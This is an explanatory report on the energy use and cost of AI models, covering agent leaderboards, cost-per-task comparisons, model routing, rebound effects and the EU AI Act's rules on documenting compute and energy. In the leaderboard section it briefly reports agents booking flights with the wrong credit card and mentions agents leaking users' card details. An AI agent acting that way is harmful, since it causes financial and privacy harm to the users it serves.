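Oviedo's group compared its results with the only two energy figures that companies have published for ordinary requests, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Both fall within the middle half of the group's results. This agreement and the other estimates that Bahi collected support the approximate energy use the group found for a short answer. The comparison is a weak test of the method, though, because the top of that middle range is nearly four times the bottom, and neither company disclosed the model or the length of the answers.

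The group also checked its estimate of 10.6 Wh for long reasoning answers against ML.ENERGY's measurement of 7.45 Wh per answer for DeepSeek-R1 on B200 chips. To convert the measurement to the older H100, the researchers multiplied it by 2.8, the ratio of the chips' speeds, and got 20.9 Wh, about twice their estimate. But the B200 also draws more power than the H100. ML.ENERGY's median energy saving of 35% for the B200 implies a factor of about 1.5, which would give 11.5 Wh, closer to the group's estimate than its table suggests.

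No one can currently test CLEER independently against company figures, because the group already uses the available disclosures to calibrate its estimates. The figures can't be used to check its rankings either. According to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. Gamazaychikov told the site he hopes companies that disagree with the estimates will respond with data.

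A useful disclosure would give the energy per input and output token for at least two named models, along with the measurement boundary and the typical load. Sustainable AI Group says it would replace its estimates with trustworthy measurements of this kind. Comparing these measurements with the older estimates would then show how large the errors had been, and whether CLEER had at least ranked the models correctly.

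Providers of open models could help sooner, since their customers know which model they are using. In October 2026, the Swedish provider Berget AI released a method for calculating the emissions of each request (*New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more*, 2026). For Kimi K3, an open model, the company puts typical emissions at 0.4 grams of CO2 per request in Sweden and 3.2 grams in Texas on the same hardware. If such a provider also published metered energy, researchers could estimate the model's energy from speed alone, as they would for a closed model, and compare the estimate with the metered figure.

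## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and choosing a model for deployment

Customers rarely know how much energy a model uses, but they know what they pay for it, so they usually measure cost in money per task when choosing among finished models. Test results often give only the share of tasks a model solved, which is not enough to decide whether a better model is worth its price. The missing cost figure matters most for agents, which call a model many times and can use hundreds of thousands of tokens on one attempt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured both cost and accuracy for a wide range of agent tasks.

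### How the leaderboard works

The researchers tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. They also varied the scaffold, the prompts, tools and control software that turn a model into an agent. Their software ran the tests on hundreds of rented machines at once, logged every call to a model and converted the tokens into dollars at 24 September 2025 prices. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. The researchers didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-navigation benchmark because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.

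The Holistic Agent Leaderboard plots accuracy against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. On one science benchmark, GPT-5 solved 30% of the tasks, while o4-mini solved 27% at about a fifth of the cost. The choice between them depends on whether solving another 3% of the tasks is worth paying about five times as much.

The leaderboard's frontier is somewhat stricter than this definition, because it takes into account that a buyer can divide tasks between two models. Suppose a small model costs $0.10 a task and succeeds 60% of the time, and a large one costs $0.50 and succeeds 90% of the time. Sending each model a random half of the tasks costs $0.30 a task on average and succeeds 75% of the time. A third model that costs $0.30 and succeeds 70% of the time is therefore off the frontier, although neither of the other two is both cheaper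 and more often successful.

On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 per million input tokens, was on it for seven of the nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1, at $15, was on it for one of the eight it was tested on. But a very cheap model can be on the frontier despite low accuracy, so being on it doesn't mean a model is good enough for a particular job.

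Kapoor and colleagues ran four models at a lower and a higher reasoning setting, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. They write in the abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. The result is still good evidence against assuming that a higher setting is worth the extra cost. But the higher setting for the Claude models was only 4,096 tokens, far less than current models can use, so the result doesn't show what much longer reasoning would do.

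The scaffold can matter more than the model's price. On the web-navigation benchmark, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points. In 24 comparisons on two other benchmarks, scaffolds built for the task did better than a general-purpose one 20 times, though the general-purpose one was usually cheaper. Cost per task therefore applies to a particular combination of model and scaffold, and a buyer who changes the scaffold needs to measure the cost again.

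### Cost per task in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, the testing company whose speed measurements many energy estimates use, also publishes a cost per task. It averages the cost of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, giving each benchmark the same weight as in the score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it takes token counts from the providers and allows for the share of text that a service typically reads from its cache at a lower price. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported these results, among others:

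| Model and setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 53 | $7.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 | $3.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | 42 | $1.40 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 38 | $0.18 |

GLM-5.3-Flash matched Terra's score at 18% of the cost. Fable 5.1 was still on the company's frontier, so its score before rounding must have been slightly higher than Astra's. A buyer who chose Fable 5.1 for its overall score would have paid more than twice as much as for Astra to gain less than one point. But the overall score doesn't show differences between kinds of work. Fable 5.1 did better than Astra on long office projects and scientific coding, but worse on tasks in a computer terminal.

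These comparisons go out of date within weeks. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Meta's Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task. Nine days later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon slightly outscored Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less.

The cost also depends on what counts as a task. Claude Fable 5 averaged $3.25 per task on the whole index in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but $22.30 on the office projects (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). It cost $3.48 on a set of business tests described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 12 points lower on those tests but cost $0.03.

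ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI reasoning, has also published costs with its scores for several years. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24%, at $0.20 per task, in a contest on the foundation's second benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, gives total costs for two set-ups on the third benchmark, which consists of games with no instructions. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other adds OpenAI's tools for preserving the model's earlier reasoning and shortening long conversations.

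| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | OpenAI's tools: score | OpenAI's tools: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

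The highest reasoning effort was the cheapest in both set-ups, and in the standard one it was also the most accurate. A model that works out a game's rules sooner probably needs fewer moves, and every move requires another call to the model. Extra reasoning can therefore save money on a long task even though it makes each step more expensive. Kapoor and colleagues got different results with older models and shorter reasoning, so buyers should test the settings on their own tasks.

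A frontier also depends on which models the chart includes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, a limit that would exclude every run in the table above.

### When the more expensive model is worth it

A frontier narrows the choice, but the buyer still has to decide how much accuracy to pay for. That depends on the cost of a failure. If a task costs c, succeeds with probability p, and causes a loss of F when it fails, the expected cost is

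c + (1 − p)·F.

For the small and large models described earlier, this gives 0.10 + 0.40·F and 0.50 + 0.10·F. These are equal when 0.30·F = 0.40, so the large model is the better choice once a failure costs more than about $1.33. An employee paid $30 an hour earns that in less than three minutes. If such an employee has to spend five minutes correcting each failure, the large model is cheaper overall, even though its price is five times as high.

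Dividing price by success rate gives a different answer. The small model costs $0.17 per success and the large one $0.56. This comparison is enough to justify choosing the small model only when a failure has no consequence beyond the price of another attempt. That may be true of code that an automatic test can check, but not of a wrong answer sent to a customer.

A single value for F can also be misleading. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details. In their logs, some agents booked flights with the wrong card. Suppose the small model usually gives up when it fails, at a cost of $1, while the large one makes mistakes that cost $10. The expected cost is then $0.50 for the small model and $1.50 for the large one, so the small model is the better choice even though it fails four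 times as often.

The success rates also have to come from tasks like the buyer's own. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on a test of office software that Artificial Analysis runs, but that score includes partial credit. Astra completed only 41.6% of the workflows in full without breaking a rule. A company that can't use a half-finished workflow should put the lower figure into the formula.

The same calculation works for energy. Suppose the small model uses 1 watt-hour per task and the large one uses 5. The large model uses less energy overall if each failure leads to more than (5 − 1)/0.30, or about 13 watt-hours, of further use. If the user only has to repeat the task on the large model, a failure adds 5 watt-hours, so starting with the small model uses less energy. If someone spends 15 minutes correcting the work on a 60-watt computer, a failure adds 15 watt-hours, and the large model uses slightly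 less.

The cheapest model overall may not use the least energy. If the large model used 20 watt-hours instead of 5, the energy threshold would rise to about 63. The 15-minute correction would still justify the large model on cost, but no longer on energy.

### Why price is a poor guide to energy

A model's price covers chips, staff, research and profit as well as electricity, and the seller can change it at any time. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than for Fable 5.1. Customers can't tell from either cut whether the model now uses less energy. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists K2 Horizon, which has 375 billion parameters, at $0.00, but the chips that run it still draw power.

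Prices per token also leave out how many tokens a model uses. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.1 had the same prices, yet its average task cost 2.3 times as much. The difference must come from how many tokens each model read and wrote, and how much of its input came from cache. OpenAI charges 10% of the normal input price for cached text, while Anthropic charges 2.5% for Fable 5.2. Because no provider discloses the energy used to read cached text, customers can't tell whether either discount reflects lower electricity use.

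Counting tokens instead of dollars changes which models look efficient. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and cost for one of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and tokens for three. Token counts reflect computation more closely than dollar costs do, but the energy per token still depends on the model, the chips and the batch size. In CLEER's comparisons, the cheaper model sometimes had the higher estimated energy use.

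A price sets a rough upper limit on energy if the seller isn't losing money. Willison gives the price of DeepSeek V4 Flash as $0.27 per million output tokens. At $0.10 per kWh, that would buy 2.7 kWh, so writing 1,000 tokens should use no more than about 2.7 watt-hours. For GPT-6 Astra, the same calculation gives a limit of 500 watt-hours, which is far too high to be informative. Outside estimates of energy per token, such as CLEER's, are more useful than a limit that high.

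### How much could smaller models save?

da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025), in *Small is Sufficient*, estimated how much energy the world would save if users stopped choosing larger models than they needed. They selected the kinds of task with more than 100 million downloads on Hugging Face, which together cover 97.3% of the site's downloads. For each, they identified the model with the best score and a smaller one that balanced its score against its size. They measured the energy use of these models where they could and estimated the rest from the number of parameters.

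Switching from the best model to the smaller one saved 65.8% of the energy on average and reduced the score by 3.9%. In translation, for instance, T5-large scored 32.0 and the larger T5-11b scored 32.1, but T5-large used a quarter of the energy. The savings were largest for mature tasks, such as speech recognition, where developers have had time to build small models that work well. For image generation, the saving was only 18%.

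Many people already use small models, so the researchers also calculated the effect of switching only the users of larger models to the efficient one. This would cut energy use by 27.8%, or 31.9 TWh worldwide in 2025. The average score would rise by 4%, because some popular models are larger and worse than the efficient choice. If everyone instead used the highest-scoring model, energy use would rise by 111%.

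The finding that many users could switch models with little loss of performance is well supported, but the worldwide total is much less certain. The researchers weighted tasks by downloads, although a downloaded model may be used once or a million times. They also averaged the percentage savings without allowing for how much energy each task uses. Suppose one task accounts for 90% of uses, takes 1 joule per use and could save 10%, while another accounts for 10% of uses, takes 100 joules per use and could save 50%. Their method gives an average saving of 14%, but the true saving is 47%. They applied their average to an estimate of about 115 TWh for AI worldwide, which includes closed services with a different mix of tasks.

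A small drop in a benchmark score can also matter more than it seems. If a model's success rate falls from 90% to 86%, failures rise by 40%. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs but not for processing insurance claims.

### Routing easy requests to cheaper models

A buyer can use more than one model and route each request to the cheapest one likely to handle it. Suppose the large model in the earlier example solves every task the small one does, plus another 30% of all tasks. A perfect router would send the small model the 60% of tasks it can solve and the large model the rest, solving 90% of tasks at an average cost of $0.26. Splitting tasks randomly at the same average cost would solve only 72%, so a real router at that cost is worth having only if it solves well over 72%. With the energy figures used earlier, perfect routing would use 2.6 watt-hours per task instead of 5.

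It is difficult to know in advance which tasks are easy, but some buyers can check the answers instead. They can give every task to the small model first and pass the ones it fails to the large model. This costs $0.10 + 0.40 × $0.50 = $0.30 per task and also solves 90%. It is cheaper than using the large model for everything as long as each check costs less than $0.20. Software tests usually cost less than that, but having a lawyer read each answer would cost more.

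Customers can do a simple form of routing themselves by choosing among a provider's product tiers. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to customers for "their hardest technical work", which implies that other work can go to a cheaper model. In the September results, OpenAI's Terra tier scored four points more than its Luna tier but cost nearly eight times as much per task. Most providers also let customers choose a reasoning setting, and the ARC Prize results suggest that the lowest setting isn't always the cheapest.

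Some institutions are considering routing on a larger scale. In March 2026, more than 80 people from Dutch universities and related organisations met to discuss how to provide language models. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026) recommends sending different kinds of work to local, shared or commercial services. One university's local platform has two GPUs and handles up to about 35 simultaneous users. Much everyday work therefore doesn't need a large system. Agents are harder to plan for because they cause sudden peaks in demand, and two of the shared services had to limit how many requests users could send.

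### Do buyers consider energy?

The Dutch workshop offers some evidence about what institutions consider when they choose a model. Privacy, control over data, and avoiding both dependence on foreign companies and unpredictable token prices were among the clearest reasons for running models locally. Participants also discussed energy, but Ahmed and colleagues say that institutions don't yet measure or report it consistently. They add that their observations are not statistically representative. The participants came from organisations with an interest in running their own models, so ordinary companies may give energy even less weight.

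Buyers of commercial AI services cannot easily compare energy use. Garland and Heneghan point out that institutional customers have little information about the electricity their AI use consumes, and want providers to disclose energy use for different kinds of task and institutions to require energy reporting when they buy AI services. One Dutch institution counted about 3.5 million calls a month from its network to commercial AI providers, but the energy used cannot be reliably estimated from such a count.

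### The rebound objection

Choosing a more efficient model may save less energy than expected, because people can end up using a model more when it is cheaper to run. Economists call this a rebound effect. If the extra use is large enough that total consumption rises, they call it Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient use of coal led Britain to burn more of it. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that AI is likely to follow the same pattern.

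The size of the effect depends on how strongly demand responds to price, as *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) notes. If the price and energy of each task fall by half and the number of tasks grows by 41%, total energy falls by 29%. If the number of tasks doubles, total energy stays the same. If it triples, total energy rises by half, and only this case is Jevons' paradox.

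An individual buyer can cause a rebound too. A company with a monthly AI budget of $1,000 can run 2,000 tasks on the large model or 10,000 on the small one. If the large model uses 5 watt-hours per task and the small one uses 1, both options use 10 kWh. Switching to the small model saves energy only if the company runs fewer than 10,000 tasks instead of spending the whole budget.

As evidence of rebound, Luccioni and colleagues cite the 3.7 million GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the chips had become more efficient. They also note that data centres' total energy use has risen while their PUE has fallen. *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls rebound one of the best-supported ways in which AI harms the environment, and says that companies systematically reinvest efficiency gains in expansion. But GPU sales could also have grown because models became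 more capable or because investors expected future profits. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to know how much people would have used AI without the efficiency gains, which nobody can observe directly.

One reply is that efficiency has kept up with demand before. Luccioni and colleagues cite Koomey and Masanet, who pointed out that alarming forecasts of computers' energy use during the dot-com boom didn't come true. The forecasts relied on poor data and overlooked improvements in data centres. Patterson's group at Google argued similarly when it predicted that emissions from training would shrink. Luccioni and colleagues accept that forecasts for AI are uncertain and also want companies to publish better data, but they answer that efficiency won't necessarily keep up with demand for AI just because it has kept up before.

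*The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) contrasts Google's reported 33-fold fall in energy per median prompt with the company's warning that AI's growing energy demand may make emissions harder to reduce. The number of similar prompts would have to grow 33-fold to cancel that saving. Google hasn't published how many prompts it handles, so we can't tell from its figures whether greater efficiency has led to higher total energy use, an effect known as Jevons' paradox.

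The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat a saving per task as a total saving. But a buyer with a fixed amount of work still saves energy by using an efficient model. Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* concludes from the paper by Luccioni and colleagues that voluntary reporting probably won't be effective, because it misses much of AI's environmental impact, and that the law should therefore impose obligations on companies.

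## The EU AI Act's rules on documenting compute and energy

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep records of the computation and energy used for their general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The records go to regulators rather than customers or the public. The Act doesn't specify how companies should measure energy, and the voluntary code that explains the duty lets them omit the energy figure in some cases.

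### What developers must record, and who can see it

The duties fall on a model's provider, usually the company that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation containing the information listed in Annex XI of the Act. This includes the computational resources used for training, such as the number of operations and the training time, and the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a provider who doesn't know a model's energy consumption can estimate it from the computational resources used.

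That fallback can be very inaccurate. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B took about 6.6·10^22 FLOP, estimated from its token count. A provider that assumed 50% utilisation would estimate about 37,000 H100 chip-hours, or 26 MWh at 700 watts per chip. Meta recorded 370,000 chip-hours, which gives 259 MWh at the same power. Annex XI does not rule out the lower estimate. It also sets no measurement boundary, so one provider can count only its chips while another counts the whole data centre.

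Providers must show the documentation to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, on request. Companies that build products on a model receive less information, and it doesn't cover training compute or energy. The public gets only a summary of the training data, and the Commission must protect any trade secrets it obtains. A customer choosing between Claude and Gemini therefore can't use the Act to find out which consumes less energy.

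Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty under certain conditions, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption could cover projects like BLOOM and OLMo, whose developers published detailed accounts though no law required them to.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

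### The Model Documentation Form

Providers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code's Model Documentation Form has fields for the training time, the number of operations and the method of counting them. It also has fields for the megawatt-hours used in training and how the provider arrived at that figure.

The Green Software Foundation, an industry body that promotes low-carbon software, summarises the form as requiring energy figures for training and, where applicable, for inference. For inference, though, the form asks for a benchmark of computation, meaning the number of operations a model needs for a stated task, such as writing a certain number of tokens. This is reasonable when other companies host the model, because the provider can't know how much energy each of them uses. It is much less useful for a closed service, where the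 provider could meter its own machines. Larger batches can cut the energy per token severalfold, but the operation count would barely change.

A provider can also leave the training energy figure off the form if it lacks "critical information" from the company that supplied its computing or hardware. This exemption led to a complaint to the European Ombudsman.

### How the Commission counts operations

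The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set out how to count training compute. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but they don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers can count from the hardware, from the model's design or in any other way, as long as in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must also document their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

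A margin of 30% matters most near a legal threshold. If a provider reports 8·10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6·10^24 to 1.04·10^25, a range that includes the Act's main threshold of 10^25. The margin is still strict compared with what outsiders can achieve, since the two standard methods give results that differ by a factor of ten for Llama 3.2 1B. A developer can be more accurate because it has records of utilisation and of every stage of training.

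The guidelines count all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, so providers don't have to weight each type of arithmetic. But two runs with the same official count can differ widely in cost and energy. An H100's peak speed is twice as high at 8 bits per number as at 16, so a developer who switches to 8-bit training can do up to twice as many operations in the same chip-hours.

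The compute a provider has to count depends on the purpose. A provider counts only the computation that directly updates the parameters when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. To decide whether the model may pose systemic risk, it counts cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Included in cumulative compute | Excluded |
|---|---|
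| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Failed experiments and exploratory research |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any earlier model whose parameters the new one incorporates | Training the parent model in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
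| | Evaluations and safety testing |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Discarded samples count because a developer who keeps the best 10 of 100 generated texts had to generate all 100 to find them. Experiments don't count if they improve the model only through what people learn from them. This distinction makes sense for a rule about one model's capabilities, but it excludes most of the compute used in development. Not counting synthetic data, experiments took 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3. The rules would probably also exclude most of the compute for synthetic data, because the Allen Institute publishes its training data.

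Providers may exclude recalculation done to save memory, but those who count compute from chip-hours have to subtract it. To free memory, developers often delete intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If they recalculate everything, training takes about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the chips' records include this extra third.

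### How distillation changes the total

Suppose a developer trains a "student" model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Some of those tokens come from a "teacher" model with 400 billion parameters, which the developer had already trained on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 4 trillion tokens, of which the developer keeps 1 trillion and publishes none. Both models are dense, so training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, and generating text takes 2. The figures for experiments and evaluations are assumptions.

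| Computation | FLOP | Included? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.8·10^24 | Yes |
| Writing the teacher's 4 trillion tokens | 3.2·10^24 | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 3.6·10^25 | No |
| Failed experiments | 3.0·10^24 | No |
| Evaluations | 1.0·10^23 | No |

The official total is 5.0·10^24 FLOP, half the threshold of 10^25. All the computation behind the student totals 4.4·10^25 FLOP, nearly nine times as much. If the developer put all the teacher's text online, the official total would fall to 1.8·10^24, although the model and the electricity used would stay the same. If the developer instead built the student from some of the teacher's own parameters, the rule on reused parameters would seem to require counting the teacher's training, which would raise the official total to 4.1·10^25.

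A good argument for leaving the teacher's compute out of a student's count is that the teacher has its own count, and adding it to every student's would count the same computation many times. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. If the developer never releases the teacher, its 3.6·10^25 FLOP may not appear in any official count.

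### The thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP

The lower threshold comes from the guidelines. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, but a model below the threshold may qualify if it is unusually versatile.

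The Commission examined eight examples and chose 10^23 FLOP as the typical training compute for models with about a billion parameters. It had earlier proposed a different value, but dropped several examples below 10^23 because academic groups or non-profits had trained them only for research. In the remaining examples, the threshold corresponds only loosely to model size. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below it at 7.5·10^22 FLOP, while one with 0.6 billion exceeds it at 1.3·10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on far more text.

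Another of the eight matches Llama 3.2 1B, which is above the threshold using the Commission's hardware estimate but below it using the token count. Whether the Act's duties apply to a model can therefore depend on the estimation method.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that much compute takes about 7 million H100 GPU-hours. With the server and building factors used for Llama 3.2 1B, the run would consume roughly 8 GWh. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack.

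A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold of 10^25 operations or learning that it will. Since companies reserve chips well before a large run, under the guidelines they should estimate the total before training starts. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting throughout the model's life, because later fine-tuning adds to the total. In the notification, the provider gives the number of operations to two significant figures and explains the method.

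The provider can argue that its model is an exception, for example by submitting benchmark results that show it is far behind the most advanced models. Its safety measures don't count, because the Commission regards them as ways to manage the risk rather than evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

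### Is compute a good proxy for capability?

The case for a compute threshold is largely practical. Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, and a provider can estimate it before the model exists, which is not possible with a benchmark. The Commission still calls compute an imperfect proxy and says it will keep looking for other criteria.

The Chinchilla results show one weakness of classifying models by training compute. By the corrected formula, a 3.5-billion-parameter model could predict text as well as the 0.6-billion-parameter example after only about 1.6·10^21 FLOP of training, far below the lower threshold. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does while answering, so two models with the same training compute can perform very differently if one reasons for longer.

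The proxy also weakens with time, as developers learn to get more from each operation. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP would need only about 1.1·10^24 two years later. The later model would be just as capable but would fall below a fixed threshold. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold for this reason.

In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular reviews of the threshold, with advice from regulators and expert groups. They also want a standard counting method and clearer rules on how certain a provider must be before it notifies. Under their proposal, a provider would have to notify when it commits the resources for pretraining.

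Erben and colleagues also examine how a regulator could check what companies declare and find training runs they don't. One option for checking declarations is to compare the results of different counting methods. For Llama 3.2 1B, that would have immediately revealed the tenfold gap, though not the reason for it. To find undeclared runs, which this comparison can't detect, they consider monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers.

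American rules have used a threshold ten times as high as the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted later that year, also sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Both measures were about safety, and unlike Annex XI, neither required developers to document a model's energy use.

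### The dispute over missing energy data

Irina Orssich, the European Commission's head of sector for AI policy, said after the AI Act negotiations that the negotiators had discussed energy but "it was hardly possible to measure it" (Euronews, 2024). The resulting Act requires documentation of energy use but does not provide a method for measuring it.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who followed the Act throughout the legislative process, objected to the Code's exemption as soon as the final version appeared. *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 29 July that he had urged the Commission to correct the exemption when assessing whether the Code was adequate. On 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, according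 to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In October, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* that Lagodinsky argued the exemption violates the Act's binding text and makes the transparency duties unenforceable.

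His reading of the Act is persuasive. Annex XI requires known or estimated energy use and allows an estimate from computational resources when data is missing, but it doesn't offer the option of giving no figure. A developer who rents chips may not know how much power the servers draw or how efficient the building is, but it can estimate energy use from the chip-hours it paid for and the manufacturer's published power rating. In the measurements by Newkirk and colleagues, estimates from rated power were off by 27–37%. Such an estimate would be far more useful to a regulator than no figure.

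A voluntary code can't change the law, which is one possible defence of the exemption. The AI Office can still ask a signatory for an estimate, and the guidelines allow for more requests to companies that don't sign. But the guidelines also promise signatories greater trust, and the Commission may consider their commitments when it sets a fine. It would be awkward for the AI Office to penalise a company for using an exemption in a code that the Commission had found adequate.

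The Commission gave Lagodinsky a different answer. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission said it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, so it couldn't amend the Code to match the Act. Lagodinsky had also suggested approving the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would make it generally valid across the EU. That would ensure the Code was applied uniformly, but it could also extend the exemption to companies that hadn't signed, unless the exemption was removed first.

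Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry, case 3162/2025/MIK, on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). She asked the Commission to address the concerns about energy reporting, explain why it couldn't assess individual parts of the Code, and say how it would decide whether to adopt an implementing act. She also asked for a first meeting by 20 March.

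On 8 October 2026, the European Ombudsman announced the end of the inquiry in *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). Anjinho can't overrule the Commission, so encouraging it to meet the Act's objectives for energy data doesn't itself remove the exemption from the Code.

### An energy label for AI and a rating for data centres

The Commission has begun work on the missing method for measuring compute and energy. The Act allows it to set rules for this so that providers' documentation is comparable and verifiable. In April 2026 it asked companies to submit evidence by 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* reports that the consultation was aimed at developers of all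 sizes, companies that deploy AI and their suppliers.

The answers feed into a study of how to measure energy in training and use. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* adds that the Commission considers data on computation, electricity and hardware necessary for a complete picture. That is broader than the Code's form, which doesn't cover the electricity used in inference. The study will also support the design of a possible energy and emissions label for AI.

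A label could let customers compare models' energy use, which Annex XI does not, but the ranking can depend on the test conditions its designers choose. AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY got opposite results when they compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with dense models, so the same model could get a good or poor grade depending on the test. A label based on relative bands would also have to deal with outliers, as AI Energy Score's stars do.

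The EU is also developing a separate rating for data centres. In April, *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Spencer Jones, 2026) reported on a consultation about it, alongside the one on AI. By June, a dispute over nuclear power had delayed the rating, according to *EU tells Big Tech* (Stan, 2026). That month, the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, said that companies building data centres must support clean power and recycle their waste heat. The Commission adopted the rating, which runs from A to G, in September (Euronews, *EU moves to curb data centre energy and water use*, 2026).

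The rating applies to buildings, so it can help a company decide where to run a model but is little help in choosing the model. Moving from a data centre with the industry's average PUE of 1.52 to one with Google's average of 1.09 would cut the electricity for the same computing by 28%. CLEER's estimates for the same task differ more than 30-fold between closed models, and two such models could run in the same A-rated building.

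Access to the underlying data is also in dispute. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, has complained that EU rules keep the energy and water use of individual data centres secret, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*. It filed the complaint under the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. If the complaint succeeds, researchers could check estimates for a whole site against real figures. To work out the energy used for one answer, they would still need to know which models ran there and how much each was used.

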